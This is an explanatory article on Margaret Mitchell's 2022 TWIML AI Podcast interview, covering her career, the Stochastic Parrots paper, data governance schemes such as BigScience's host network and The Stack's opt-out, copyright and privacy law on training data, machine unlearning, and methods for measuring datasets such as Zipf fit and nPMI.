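# Margaret Mitchell on the TWIML AI Podcast (2022): data rights, measurement and documentation for ethical AI

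## The episode, its guest and what she set out to do

*Data Rights, Quantification and Governance for Ethical AI with Margaret Mitchell* is episode 572 of The TWIML AI Podcast, an interview series whose name is short for "This Week in Machine Learning". The host, Sam Charrington, released it on 12 May 2022, and it runs just under 42 minutes. His guest was Margaret (Meg) Mitchell, a computer scientist who was then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that distributes open-source AI models and datasets. The interview closed the podcast's series on that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), an academic machine learning conference.

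Machine learning means getting software to perform a task by feeding it examples instead of writing out rules. A collection of examples is a dataset, the examples a system learns from are its training data, and the resulting system is a model. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, describes a famous dataset called ImageNet, made up of some 15 million images from the web, which contractors tagged for small sums with descriptions such as "cat" or "cello". Much of Mitchell's work concerns the decisions people make, before they train a model, about which examples to collect and whom those examples will represent.

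According to TWIML's show notes (2022), she and Charrington talked about data curation (choosing and cleaning the examples) and data governance (the rules, roles and agreements that decide who may hold, use, share and delete data). They discussed how data collection had changed over the years, how to share datasets inclusively, and how to build models that neither exploit particular groups of people nor work markedly worse for them. They also covered model cards and data cards, which are formats for documenting models and datasets, and changes to data protection law in "some pretty uncertain places". TWIML's other page for the episode has "unlikely" instead of "uncertain", and "unlikely" makes better sense. Neither page names a country.

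TWIML published the recording, the summary and a reading list, but no transcript. In *Data Rights, Quantifications and Governance for Ethical AI*, a short recommendation for other listeners, James (2024) adds that Mitchell wanted human values to inspire the way people collect data, and that she discussed how to avoid data that promotes negative stereotypes. Readers who want her reasoning in detail need to turn to her papers and to interviews she gave in the same period. The reading list is a fair guide to her concerns. Five of its six papers are about how researchers gather, filter or document datasets, and the sixth, which she co-wrote, devotes its longest argument to the same subject.

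The occasion for the interview was Wiki-M3L, an ICLR workshop held on 29 April 2022 on using Wikipedia for research that is multilingual and multimodal (combining, say, text with images). As the organisers explained in ICLR's *Wiki-M3L*, language models had learned from Wikipedia's text for years, but systems that handle images had barely used Wikipedia. Most work combining vision and language was limited to a narrow vocabulary or to English. The workshop presented the winners of a competition to match images with text, using a dataset of 37 million image-text sets in 108 languages. ICLR's *Panel* (2022) lists Mitchell among the five speakers in a discussion of open data and multilingual research. The others were Omar Sanseviero, Jason Baldridge, Michael Running Wolf and Preethi Jyothi, and Lucie Kaffee moderated.

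### From image descriptions to Google

Mitchell studied linguistics, took a doctorate in computer science, and went to Microsoft Research to work on software that turns images into sentences. That work led to Seeing AI, an app that helps blind people navigate the world. She told Britney Muller in *Machine Learning Experts*, a Hugging Face interview, that she came to see ethics as her subject while doing this work. The software described white people as "people" and Black people as "black people", as though white were the default.

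Then she gave the software a sequence of photographs of a huge explosion at a place where many people worked. The photographer had stood on the second or third storey of a building very close to the blast. The software produced a caption to the effect that the scene was awesome and beautiful, and the view was great.

Mitchell traced the caption to the training data. People photograph sunsets and fireworks but seldom disasters, so a model that learns from their pictures will associate bright colour in the sky with pleasure. The code had no fault, and a benchmark (a standard test for ranking models) would not have exposed the problem if its test pictures were skewed in the same way. Mitchell concluded that such a model, given the power to act, would be "one hop away" from one that blew up buildings because it found explosions beautiful. She offered this as a thought experiment, and it is a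 large leap from a captioning system. By her account, this was when she lost interest in raising benchmark scores and wanted to change how the field chooses data and tests models.

She pursued that at Google, where she founded the Ethical AI team and led it with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had advised research on face-detection software that worked less well on Black people. Their partnership ended in a dispute over a paper that surveyed the known hazards of large language models. In late November 2020, Simonite reports, the Google executive Megan Kacholia told Gebru to retract the paper or remove her own name and those of several team members. Simonite writes that the paper had already passed internal review, but Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, said it was subpar and that Gebru and her collaborators had not followed the approval process. Gebru offered to remove her name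 if Google disclosed who had reviewed the work and set up a more transparent process. Otherwise, she would leave once her team was stable. Google rejected the offer and ended her employment at once. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned.

Mitchell believed that racism and sexism were behind Gebru's departure, and she wrote a script to search her corporate email for evidence. Google suspended her access in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. In a statement for Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), the company said it had confirmed "multiple violations" of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential business documents and other employees' private data. In a tweet quoted in Bloomberg News' *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021), Mitchell said that Gebru's firing had traumatised the team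 and that Google was increasingly punishing them for that trauma. When Google suspended Mitchell, her union had voiced concern that the company was retaliating for her activism and her support of Gebru, as Kahn (2021) reported in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*.

The two accounts agree about the search, since Mitchell herself told the press that she had used automated software to scan emails for examples of discrimination. Simonite's sources inside Google said she was retrieving her own notes on such incidents. Those notes would presumably name colleagues, so the same files could be both her evidence and the "private data of other employees". Google's motive is still disputed, and neither the company's statement nor Mitchell's tweets can show whether it would have dismissed another manager for the same search or used a breach of policy to get rid of a critic.

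### "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots"

The disputed paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, appeared in March 2021. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, was its lead author, and Gebru was a co-author. Mitchell signed it "Shmargaret Shmitchell" and gave her affiliation as "The Aether".

Bender and colleagues define a language model as a system trained to predict text, which it does by estimating how likely each possible next or missing piece is, given the words around it. These models were growing quickly. BERT, a Google model from 2019, had 340 million parameters (numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on 16 gigabytes of text. Switch-C, from 2021, had 1.57 trillion parameters and 745 gigabytes of text, an increase of over 4,600 times in parameters and nearly 50 times in text in about two years. The paper's subtitle is "Can Language Models Be Too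 Big?"

Bender and colleagues begin with environmental harm. They cite an estimate that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person accounts for about five tonnes a year. That procedure used an unusually wasteful method in which software tries out many model designs. They compare the energy used by a single training run of the basic BERT model to that of one flight across America. Their point about fairness, which does not depend on the larger figure, is that people in the Maldives, who face rising seas, bear some of the harm from training ever larger English models, while nobody was building comparable models for their own language, Dhivehi.

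The longest part of the argument concerns training data, which is why the paper belongs on the reading list for an episode about data rights. Bender and colleagues argue that even a very large sample of the web leaves people out, and they list where this happens. Access to the internet is uneven. OpenAI built GPT-2's training data from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Even on Wikipedia, the subject of Mitchell's workshop, women and girls made up between 8.8% and 15% of contributors in surveys. Filtering excludes still more people. The makers of one widely used web dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them to do with sex, and so discarded pages on which gay and transgender people write about themselves.

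Bender and colleagues say that the makers of a dataset too large to document afterwards have "documentation debt". They recommend budgeting for documentation at the start and collecting only as much data as that budget can cover. Applied literally, this would have ruled out most of the models in their own table. They anticipate the objection that smaller models would deprive people of benefits such as automatic captions for deaf users. They answer that the largest models were too slow for live captioning anyway, and that speech recognition could be improved in other ways.

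The title comes from a separate claim about meaning. Bender and colleagues argue that a language model learns from the form of text alone, with no access to what the text is about and no intention to communicate. Readers supply the meaning, they say, because people can't help treating fluent language as the product of a mind. They therefore call the model a parrot, and a "stochastic" one because it strings words together according to probabilities. They warn that people may trust the output when they shouldn't. In one case, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew.

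The claim about data holds up much better than the claim that models lack understanding. The experimental evidence for the latter came from BERT and its contemporaries, whose scores on comprehension tests depended on accidental cues in the questions. That evidence has little bearing on the far more capable systems of 2026. But a model could understand a great deal and still have learned from text that overrepresents young men on Reddit. The phrase "stochastic parrots" has nevertheless outlasted the rest of the paper in public debate. Bender's University of Washington page lists an IEEE Spectrum interview from June 2026 in which she revisits it.

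### Building ethics in from the start

Mitchell left Google without severance and took consulting work while she talked to other large technology companies. In August 2021 she joined Hugging Face, then a firm of about 60 people. She explained the choice that October in Tech Brew's *AI-ethics pioneer Margaret Mitchell on her five-year plan*. At Microsoft and Google she had become good at "retrofitting" ethical processes onto companies that had grown up without them, and her experience at Google showed how hard that could be. She now wanted an employer built on ethical values from the start. An invitation to lead data governance for BigScience, an international collaboration building a language model, gave her the chance to try this on a project that was still taking shape.

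Tech Brew raised the objection with her that a company that makes language models easier to obtain may also spread the harms she had warned about. She replied mostly about BigScience, which she distinguished from Hugging Face. She answered more directly in a later interview with TIME. She agreed that malicious people can misuse open models, but said they still need a social media platform or some other service to reach a mass audience, and that safeguards belong there. That reply works better for propaganda than for misuse that needs no audience, such as fraud against a single victim.

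She also wanted to write code again. She told Muller that people in the field assume she is not technical, call her a linguist or an ethicist, and take her seriously only once she starts talking about technical matters. She told Tech Brew she worried that people thought she wanted to stop technology, when she was "very tech-positive" and wanted it to proceed more slowly and with regulation. At Hugging Face she was working on tools for engineers, statistical methods for examining datasets, and ways to fill out model cards automatically, since developers who want to launch a product do not want to stop and think about documentation.

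Other tools were meant to let non-programmers query datasets directly. Mitchell told Muller that anyone who wanted to know what a dataset contained had to log in to a server and write a query in SQL, a language for searching databases. People who could not do this had to rely on engineers, even if they had the training to spot a social problem in the data. Such tools can only help where the data is available, and Bender and colleagues had already noted that OpenAI did not make GPT-3's training data openly available.

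This comes from her conviction that the main problem is who gets to take part. When Muller asked whether there was proof that diverse teams get better results, Mitchell said yes and offered an analogy. She said an engineer searching for a good solution starts from different places, and a project should likewise draw its people from different backgrounds. The analogy gives a reason to expect better results, but it isn't the proof Muller asked about.

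She told Tech Brew that she wanted documentation of datasets and models to become so normal within a year that leaving it out would seem strange. Within five years, or by October 2026, she hoped to have done something meaningful about people's right to contest how data and models represent them.

Mitchell stayed at Hugging Face and returned to her worry about models with the power to act, this time in more practical terms. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), she, Avijit Ghosh and two other colleagues at the company rank AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks) on five levels. The levels range from software in which the model has no influence on what the program does next to agents that write and run their own code beyond any limits set in advance. Mitchell and her colleagues argue that the risks to people, above all to their safety, grow as users give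 up more control, and that developers should not build agents at the top level but should build ones over which humans keep some control.

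## Data rights: consent, objection and who controls training data

In October 2021, Mitchell told Tech Brew she hoped that the prevailing rule for data, which she summed up as "whoever finds it, owns it", would change fundamentally by 2026. At the time, a developer could copy someone's writing from the web and train a model on it, and the writer had no way to refuse.

The right she had in mind, called contestation, would let people have such data removed or changed. Consent is a stronger demand, since a developer has to obtain it before using the data. Mitchell said that contestation raised several research questions: how to find the disputed text in the training data, how to remove it from a model that has already learned from it, and who owned the text originally.

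### Six roles and a chain of contracts

At BigScience, more than a thousand researchers spent a year building BLOOM, a multilingual language model, and its training corpus, ROOTS. Mitchell co-wrote *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* there (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022), which proposes an international structure that would let people keep some control over their text after sharing it. The structure has six roles, and one organisation may hold several.

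| Role | Task | Who might fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Data rights-holder | Decides whether to share the data | A social media user, a radio station |
| Data provider | Brings data into the structure | An archive, a newspaper |
| Data host | Stores the data and controls access to it | A national library |
| Data modeler | Requests data and trains models on it | A university research team |
| Data stewardship organisation | Brings the others together and supplies template contracts and tools | Representatives of every role |
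| Data helper | Checks that decisions respect people's rights and local law | Lawyers, advocacy groups |

Text passes from rights-holder to provider to host to modeler. The host signs contracts with both providers and modelers. Each party must pass on the restrictions it received and may add its own. For instance, if a newspaper allows only non-profit research, the host must hold every modeler to that limit. Modelers also promise not to distribute copies, and the host may require them to fetch a fresh version of the dataset after a fixed period.

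Suppose a nurse in Nairobi once described her illness on a web forum under her real name. A Kenyan library hosts the forum's archive, which the forum's owner provided, and a university team is using the archive to train a model. The nurse finds her post and asks the library to remove it. The library checks her request against Kenyan law and the structure's guidelines, then deletes the post. When the team next refreshes its copy of the archive, the post disappears from that copy too. Jernite and colleagues wanted hosts all over the world so that people like her could deal with one institution in their own country, under a law that both sides know.

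The team may be able to keep the model it finished last month. Under the paper's template contract between hosts and providers, the host must delete the data when the contract ends, but "derived work" that already exists is exempt, and the definition is broad enough to include a trained model. The template also lets a provider choose to have its data published under an open licence. Once that happens, the data can't be recalled, even if the nurse wants it to be.

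Jernite and colleagues insist on the ban on copying because deletion achieves little without it. Once thousands of people have downloaded a file, the host can delete only its own copy, and versions that still contain personal information may circulate for years. But researchers also rely on unrestricted copying to check one another's work. Two teams with the same unchanging dataset can compare their models fairly and repeat each other's experiments, which they can't do if the dataset shrinks whenever somebody objects. As a partial answer, Jernite, Pai and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Social Context of LLMs* that hosts publish standard descriptions of the data for anyone to inspect and give researchers access for specific purposes. Outsiders could then check much about a dataset, though they still couldn't rerun an experiment on text that the host had since deleted.

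Public repositories, where anyone can upload a dataset, do badly by this standard. Jernite and colleagues cite the one run by Hugging Face, where both Jernite and Mitchell worked, as an example, and call such sites "structurally unable" to provide the oversight they wanted. Each uploader has to work out whether sharing the data is legal, and uploaders often lack the expertise or money to do this. The site can hardly enforce the rules, and nobody is responsible for hearing from the people in the data.

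Their more hopeful comparison is with Wikimedia, the family of projects that includes Wikipedia. Its contributors resemble rights-holders, its editors look after the data, and the Wikimedia Foundation does the work of the stewardship organisation and the helpers. Volunteers write and revise the rules and have built many of the tools for applying them, which shows that distributed governance can work at a very large scale. But the comparison is weaker on contestation. Wikipedia's contributors know that they are publishing under an open licence, which the nurse did not, and Wikimedia offers its content for bulk download. Its licences also limit what contributors can later forbid, and Jernite and colleagues note that some indigenous communities fear exploitation if they share their knowledge on those terms.

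### What BigScience built

In *Data Governance*, an early planning page, BigScience's organisers asked hosts to serve their data for at least a year. They were approaching possible partners in the United States, Japan, Kenya, France and Vietnam. They still listed how a person would ask for data to be removed as an open question.

The network was not ready when BLOOM's training began, and in June 2022 Jernite, Pai and colleagues wrote that they were still building the organisation. BigScience instead applied parts of the plan. It sought permission directly from some providers, including the French newspaper *Le Monde*, and kept its sources separate until the last stages of processing so that it could handle each one individually.

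*The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting dataset, which contains 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Participants picked and documented the sources for 62% of it. Many of these sources came from events held with local groups such as Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages. The other 38% came from OSCAR, a dataset of text gathered automatically from the web. The team said it used OSCAR because BLOOM would otherwise have been hard to compare with earlier models, and because the project was about a third short of the data that its computing budget could use.

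Laurençon and colleagues acknowledge that this was in tension with their values of consent and privacy. They removed details such as email addresses and phone numbers, but said that identifying the individual writers of crawled text and asking their permission was "next to impossible". The hand-picked share has a similar weakness, because choosing a website does not obtain its writers' consent. For the sites that participants recommended, the team took the pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. A software bug also restricted the code in ROOTS to projects under the GPL, a licence that requires anyone who distributes a program built on the code to share that program on the same terms. Programmers who favour such licences have been among the strongest critics of training on their work.

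BigScience released 223 of the 498 component datasets and invited researchers who needed the rest to apply. Users had to commit to the project's ethical charter before getting access. The datasets are on Hugging Face, so ROOTS ended up on the kind of site that Jernite and colleagues had judged unfit for the purpose, though with restricted access. BigScience showed that a large project can trace its sources and match the terms of release to each of them, but the chain of contracts went untested because the network of local hosts was never in place.

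### Opting out of The Stack

Mitchell's next project with a removal process, The Stack, was much simpler. It is a dataset of source code from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work in folders called repositories. In *The Stack*, a paper Mitchell co-wrote, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) kept only code under permissive licences, which place few conditions on reuse, and deliberately left out code under the GPL.

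Using only permissively licensed code reduced the team's data in 30 programming languages from 29.6 terabytes to 3.1. Small models trained on the permissive Python code could match earlier systems' published scores on programming tests, but models trained on code under every licence did much better.

Programmers had mostly chosen their licences before anyone trained language models on code, so a licence is poor evidence of what they think about that use. BigCode, the collaboration behind the dataset, led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, therefore added an opt-out, under which it uses the data unless the owner objects. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) describes the process. A programmer types a GitHub username into a tool called "Am I in The Stack", sees which of their repositories the dataset contains, and can send a removal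 request in two clicks. GitHub confirms the person's identity, and BigCode leaves the code out of later versions.

Few people asked for their code to be removed. *SantaCoder* (2023), a paper on the project's first model, reports that nine people had done so by the end of October 2022. They owned 299 repositories, of which 138 were in the dataset. Hughes and colleagues put the total at 44 people when BigCode prepared the data for its larger model, StarCoder. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports that the project removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations before training the next generation. Those repositories accounted for 22,066 files in a collection of hundreds of millions, and a malware scan of the training data removed more than twice as many files.

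The low number of opt-outs could mean that programmers don't mind their code being used, or equally that few had heard of the dataset. BigCode held interviews and workshops with 50 programmers, and most felt neutral or positive about the use of their permissively licensed code. Nobody interviewed wanted to opt out, but they liked knowing and having the choice. However, people who attend workshops on data rights are not typical, and most of these came from North America and Europe. Some of those who did opt out said that BigCode should have asked first, or that it was unfair to use their work without paying. Others thought their code was too poor to learn from.

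The opt-out is incomplete even for people who know about it. Only a repository's owner can use the two-click form, so someone who wrote half of another person's project has to email the team about specific concerns. A permissive licence also lets anyone copy the code into their own repository, and the author's opt-out request doesn't cover that copy. The Stack had been downloaded 50,200 times by May 2023. Users agree to replace their copies with the latest usable version, much as modelers would in the BigScience plan. But BigCode has no host between users and the data, and an old copy on a private server is hard to detect.

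But openness also made the opt-out possible, because people can't search for their own code in a dataset that a company keeps secret. Kocetkov and colleagues also argue that outsiders can find and report problems in open data. This conflicts with the BigScience plan, which protects people by limiting access. A dataset that anyone can search but only approved users can download would ease the conflict, though it would make researchers' work somewhat harder.

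### Fair use, opt-outs and the law

American developers who train models on other people's work usually rely on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. Developers say that a model learns general patterns from a book and does not replace it. They also say that nobody could negotiate with millions of authors, and the ROOTS team's experience supports this. A strict rule of prior consent would have excluded much of BLOOM's training data, and it would favour companies that can afford to buy licences in bulk.

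The argument for consent starts from the fact that people wrote their work for another purpose and get nothing from its use in training. Kocetkov and colleagues also ask whether the creators of public code should control its use even if the law allows training on it. Asking everyone first is often impractical, but that doesn't justify keeping the data of people who object. The Stack removed such data and lost very little, because so few people objected. An opt-in rule would have produced a far smaller dataset.

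American courts have so far ruled partly for copyright holders and partly for AI developers. In February 2025 a federal judge ruled in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* that copying a rival's legal summaries to build a competing search tool was not fair use. That June, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had not produced good evidence of harm to the market for their books. He added that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

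Anthropic settled the *Bartz* case in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. It agreed to destroy the pirated files but kept its models unchanged. Authors could claim only for books registered with the US Copyright Office. The settlement did nothing for the people Mitchell was talking about, whose forum posts or photographs end up in training data. Under Judge Alsup's reasoning, an author cannot stop a developer from training on a copy of the book that the developer has bought.

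European law comes closer to contestation. A 2019 directive lets developers copy works they can lawfully access, unless the rights-holder has reserved the right, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these notices. This opt-out has the same gap as The Stack's, because the website's operator usually controls the notice and people who post on someone else's site must rely on the operator to object.

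The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives individuals rights to object to some uses of their personal data and to have it erased. In May 2025, Meta began training AI on the public posts of adult European users, relying on their right to object and offering them a form to do so. A court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's request to stop the company. Europeans on Meta's platforms can therefore object to their data being used for training, which Mitchell said in 2021 that nobody could do, but they have to act themselves, preferably before training starts.

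Mitchell still sounded far from her goal when she testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024. In her written statement, *Oversight of AI* (Mitchell, 2024), she said that developers still collected data for sheer volume and not in a way that respected people's rights and wishes. She asked Congress to fund datasets with proper consent, licensing and, where applicable, payment. She can point to The Stack's opt-out as her own modest but meaningful contribution to the two hopes she had in 2021. The wider rule has changed most for publishers and authors with registered works and lawyers, and much less for everyone else.

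### Getting data out of a trained model

Each training example slightly adjusts many of a model's parameters, and later examples adjust them again, so the model usually contains no separate record of an example that could be deleted. The only sure way to remove an example's influence is to retrain the model without it, which for a large model can cost as much as the original training.

Researchers have looked for shortcuts, known as machine unlearning, which adjust a finished model until it behaves as though it had never seen the data. But a model can stop repeating information that it still contains. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the models kept 21% of the knowledge the methods were meant to remove. When the team compressed the models by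 storing their parameters less precisely, a routine way to make them cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%. An unlearned model may therefore satisfy the person who complained but still reveal the information to someone else.

Courts disagree about whether a trained model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025 the High Court in London found that an image generator was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because it did not store them. A week later a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics, because simple prompts could make them reproduce the lyrics. This matters to people who contest the use of their data, because a duty to delete copies covers a trained model only if the model counts as a copy.

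BigCode treated removing data from a trained model as an unsolved problem and tried to keep private information out from the start. Hughes and colleagues describe how 1,399 paid workers in 35 countries marked names, passwords and similar details in 12,000 samples of code. The team used these labels to train a detector, then masked the details it found before training StarCoder. The detector worked well but made mistakes, and it could not identify harmless-looking lines that a programmer would later regret sharing.

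Regulators can go further and order a company to delete an entire model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete the models it had developed from its customers' pictures. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in December 2024 that those regulators could also order the deletion of a model built on unlawfully processed personal data. Deleting a model removes the data it holds, but no regulator is likely to order this for a model used by millions of people because one person wants her post removed.

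## Quantification: measuring what is in a dataset

Removing data from a finished model is hard, so it matters what data developers train it on. Four papers on TWIML's reading list for the episode examine how developers choose and check that data. *Data Cascades in High-Stakes AI* (2021) deals most directly with harm. Nithya Sambasivan and five colleagues at Google interviewed 53 people who built AI for uses such as health care, lending and wildlife conservation. Twenty-three worked in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa.

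Sambasivan uses "data cascade" to mean a chain of problems that starts with a fault in the data and surfaces much later, often once people are using the system. About 92% of the interviewees had experienced at least one, and 45% had experienced two or more on a single project. The most common cause, which 55% reported, was that developers trained systems on clean data and then used them in conditions where rain, dust or a shifted camera changed what the sensors recorded. Cascades that began when AI developers made decisions about data from a field they did not know affected 43%, and 21% blamed poor documentation. Interviewees said that teams had to throw datasets away and collect them again, and that some systems harmed the communities they were meant to serve. Sambasivan's team chose people doing high-stakes work and relied on their recollections, so the 92% figure does not apply to the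 whole industry. One interviewee's explanation, "Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work", became part of the paper's title.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), by Jesse Dodge, Mitchell and six colleagues, audits C4, a dataset Google filtered from a 2019 copy of the web. "Stochastic Parrots" had criticised the filter that dropped pages containing "bad" words. Dodge's team sorted 100,000 of the dropped pages by topic and found that only 31% fell into groups that were mainly sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science and law. Using software that guesses a writer's dialect from vocabulary, the team found that the filter had removed 42% of the pages classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, against 6% for white-aligned English. The exact figures are uncertain, because the software was trained on tweets and may partly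 mistake profane writing for dialect. The team also read samples of dropped pages that mentioned "gay" or "lesbian", and found that 36% of the "gay" sample and 22% of the "lesbian" sample were neither offensive nor sexual. The rest were roughly the kind of page the filter was meant to catch.

Developers have also used filters trained to select good writing. Suchin Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt one for *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), following OpenAI's approach for GPT-3. Such a filter is trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from ordinary web text, and it keeps new pages that resemble the first group. Gururangan's team ran it on about 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. It gave higher scores to articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas. The filter's scores did not track the reliability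 of news sites or the literary acclaim of books, so they are hard to defend as a general measure of quality, even if those schools do publish better writing.

*Data and its (dis)contents* (2021), a survey by Amandalynne Paullada and four colleagues, describes such cases as part of a wider pattern. It collects examples of datasets that left groups out or labelled them in degrading terms, and of models that passed tests by exploiting accidental cues. It attributes these problems to a research culture in which researchers take data as given and compete on benchmark scores. Mitchell told Muller that it was one of her favourite papers, but admitted some bias because its authors included members of her team at Google.

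Only Sambasivan's interviews describe damage outside the laboratory. The work on filters shows whose writing is removed, but not that models trained on the filtered data serve those people worse.

### Five kinds of measurement

Sambasivan's team had called for metrics of how good data is, because "it is hard to improve something we can not measure". *Measuring Data* (Mitchell, Luccioni and colleagues, December 2022), published seven months after the podcast, quoted that passage and tried to turn scattered techniques into a recognised task. It defines a data measurement as something that quantifies how much of a property the data has, comes from the data's own composition, and can be built up or derived from units such as words, sentences, images or pixels. It sorts existing measurements into five families.

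| Family | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart two items or groups are | Levenshtein distance: the fewest single-character edits that turn one word into another ("colour" to "color" takes one) |
| Density | How closely items cluster | Average similarity between an item and its nearest neighbours; a low value marks an outlier |
| Diversity | How varied the items are | Distinct words as a share of all words ("the cat saw the dog" scores 4 out of 5) |
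| Tendency | Typical values and the shape of the whole | Fit to Zipf's law |
| Association | Which items occur together | Normalised pointwise mutual information |

A developer can use these numbers while still collecting data. For instance, if average sentence length changes sharply from one batch of web pages to the next, the developer can look at the new source and decide whether to keep using it. Mitchell and colleagues also list measurements outside the five families, such as the number of duplicates. They complained in 2022 that few dataset makers counted duplicates, although earlier research had shown that they harm language models. Removing duplicates has since become routine, probably because it saves computing and improves performance, benefits that developers don't get from a measurement that only shows whom a dataset leaves out.

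Zipf's law is the observation that a word's frequency in natural language is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency rank. If the most common word in a collection occurs 60,000 times, the second should occur about 30,000 times, the third 20,000 and the hundredth 600. More generally, frequency is proportional to 1 divided by the rank raised to a power that is close to 1 and varies between languages. To measure how closely a dataset fits the law, software counts every word, finds the best-fitting power and calculates how far the real counts lie from the ideal curve.

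A poor fit to Zipf's law suggests that something other than ordinary prose has got into the dataset. For example, if a script that collects web pages fails to strip out their formatting code, tag names such as "div" and "span" will rank among the most common "words" and distort the curve. Mitchell told Muller that Hugging Face had released a tool for this check, which people can also run on a model's output to see how closely it resembles natural language. A good fit is much weaker evidence, because hateful or false text can also follow Zipf's law, and in 1957 the psychologist George Miller showed that even random typing roughly follows it.

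### Words that occur together

Association measures come closer to Mitchell's concern with stereotypes. Normalised pointwise mutual information (nPMI) is a score from −1 to 1 for how much more or less often two terms occur together than chance predicts:

nPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))] / −ln p(x,y)

Here p(x) is the share of items that contain x, and p(x,y) is the share that contain both x and y. If the terms occurred independently, p(x,y) would equal p(x) times p(y), so the fraction in square brackets would be 1 and its logarithm would be 0. The score is 1 when each term occurs only with the other, and it approaches −1 as p(x,y) approaches 0.

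In an invented set of 10,000 image captions, "woman" occurs in 400, "smile" in 200 and both in 32. By chance, the two words would occur together in 8 captions (400 × 200 ÷ 10,000), so they do so four times as often as expected. The nPMI is the natural logarithm of 4 (1.39) divided by −ln 0.0032 (5.74), where 0.0032 is the share of captions containing both words. This gives about 0.24. "Man" occurs in 600 captions and appears with "smile" in 12, exactly the number expected by chance, so its nPMI with "smile" is 0. In these captions, smiling is therefore associated with women but not with men.

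Dividing by −ln p(x,y) normalises the score. The undivided score, PMI, favours rare words. If "tiara" occurs in only one caption, and that caption also contains "woman", its PMI with "woman" is 3.2. That is more than twice the 1.4 for "smile", which occurs with "woman" in 32 captions. After the division, the scores are 0.35 and 0.24. "Tiara" still ranks higher, based on a single caption, so anyone who reads a ranking by nPMI should also look at the counts.

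Aka, Burke and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth*, tried the method on Open Images, a public dataset of millions of pictures with nearly 20,000 possible labels. Mitchell, a co-author, did the work while at Google. Most tests of fairness need ground truth, meaning labels people have checked, but checking 20,000 labels on every picture is impractical. The team instead used labels that software had predicted. For each label, they calculated its association with "woman" and with "man" and ranked the labels by the difference. They repeated this with several other measures of association.

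The choice of measure greatly changed which labels ranked as most skewed. The top 100 by PMI each appeared on at most 10,551 images. The top 100 by demographic parity, which compares the share of women's pictures that carry a label with the share of men's, each appeared on at least 6,104. Labels in the nPMI top 100 appeared on between 34 and 270,748 images. The 15 labels most skewed towards women by nPMI included "Lipstick", "Mascara", "Model", "Long Hair" (56,832 images) and "Dido Flip", a haircut (140 images). Mitchell and colleagues later cited this work for the claim that nPMI can expose a stereotype linking "woman" and "smile". In the published lists, however, "Smile" is in the top 15 for demographic parity but not for nPMI.

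Aka and colleagues prefer nPMI because it picks up both common and rare labels. This is a good practical reason, but without ground truth they could not test whether the nPMI list contains more genuine bias than the others, and they left a comparison with checked labels to future work. The score also cannot distinguish a model that applies the label "lipstick" to every picture of a woman from one that correctly detects lipstick. It doesn't account for how the labels relate either, so a photograph of a woman beside a smiling man adds to the link between "woman" and "smile" just as a photograph of a smiling woman does.

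### From a skewed dataset to an injured person

Mitchell and colleagues concede that several of their measurements depend on a model as well as the dataset being measured. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so the score varies with the model used. Some measures of image quality and variety rely on models trained on ImageNet and inherit that dataset's well-documented biases. If everyone used the same model, scores would be comparable, but that model's biases would affect every comparison.

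They also warn that numbers can give partial or subjective judgements "an undeserved veneer of objectivity". Their example is a school test. It records how pupils did on one set of tasks, but officials may treat it as a measure of ability and ignore class size and teachers' pay. The quality filter that Gururangan studied is an example from AI. It gave every page a precise score that partly reflected the wealth of the writer's neighbourhood. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want developers to publish each measurement with its definition and assumptions, and to say where the data came from.

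A more basic objection is that a skewed dataset does harm only if a model learns the skew, a product acts on it and somebody loses as a result. An app that sorts holiday photographs might learn the link between "woman" and "smile" in the invented captions with no ill effect. A hiring tool trained on the same captions to rate applicants' warmth from their pictures could lead employers to reject people. The number is 0.24 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish the harmful use from the harmless one. It is also no help in deciding whether to change the data, since women may really smile more often when photographed.

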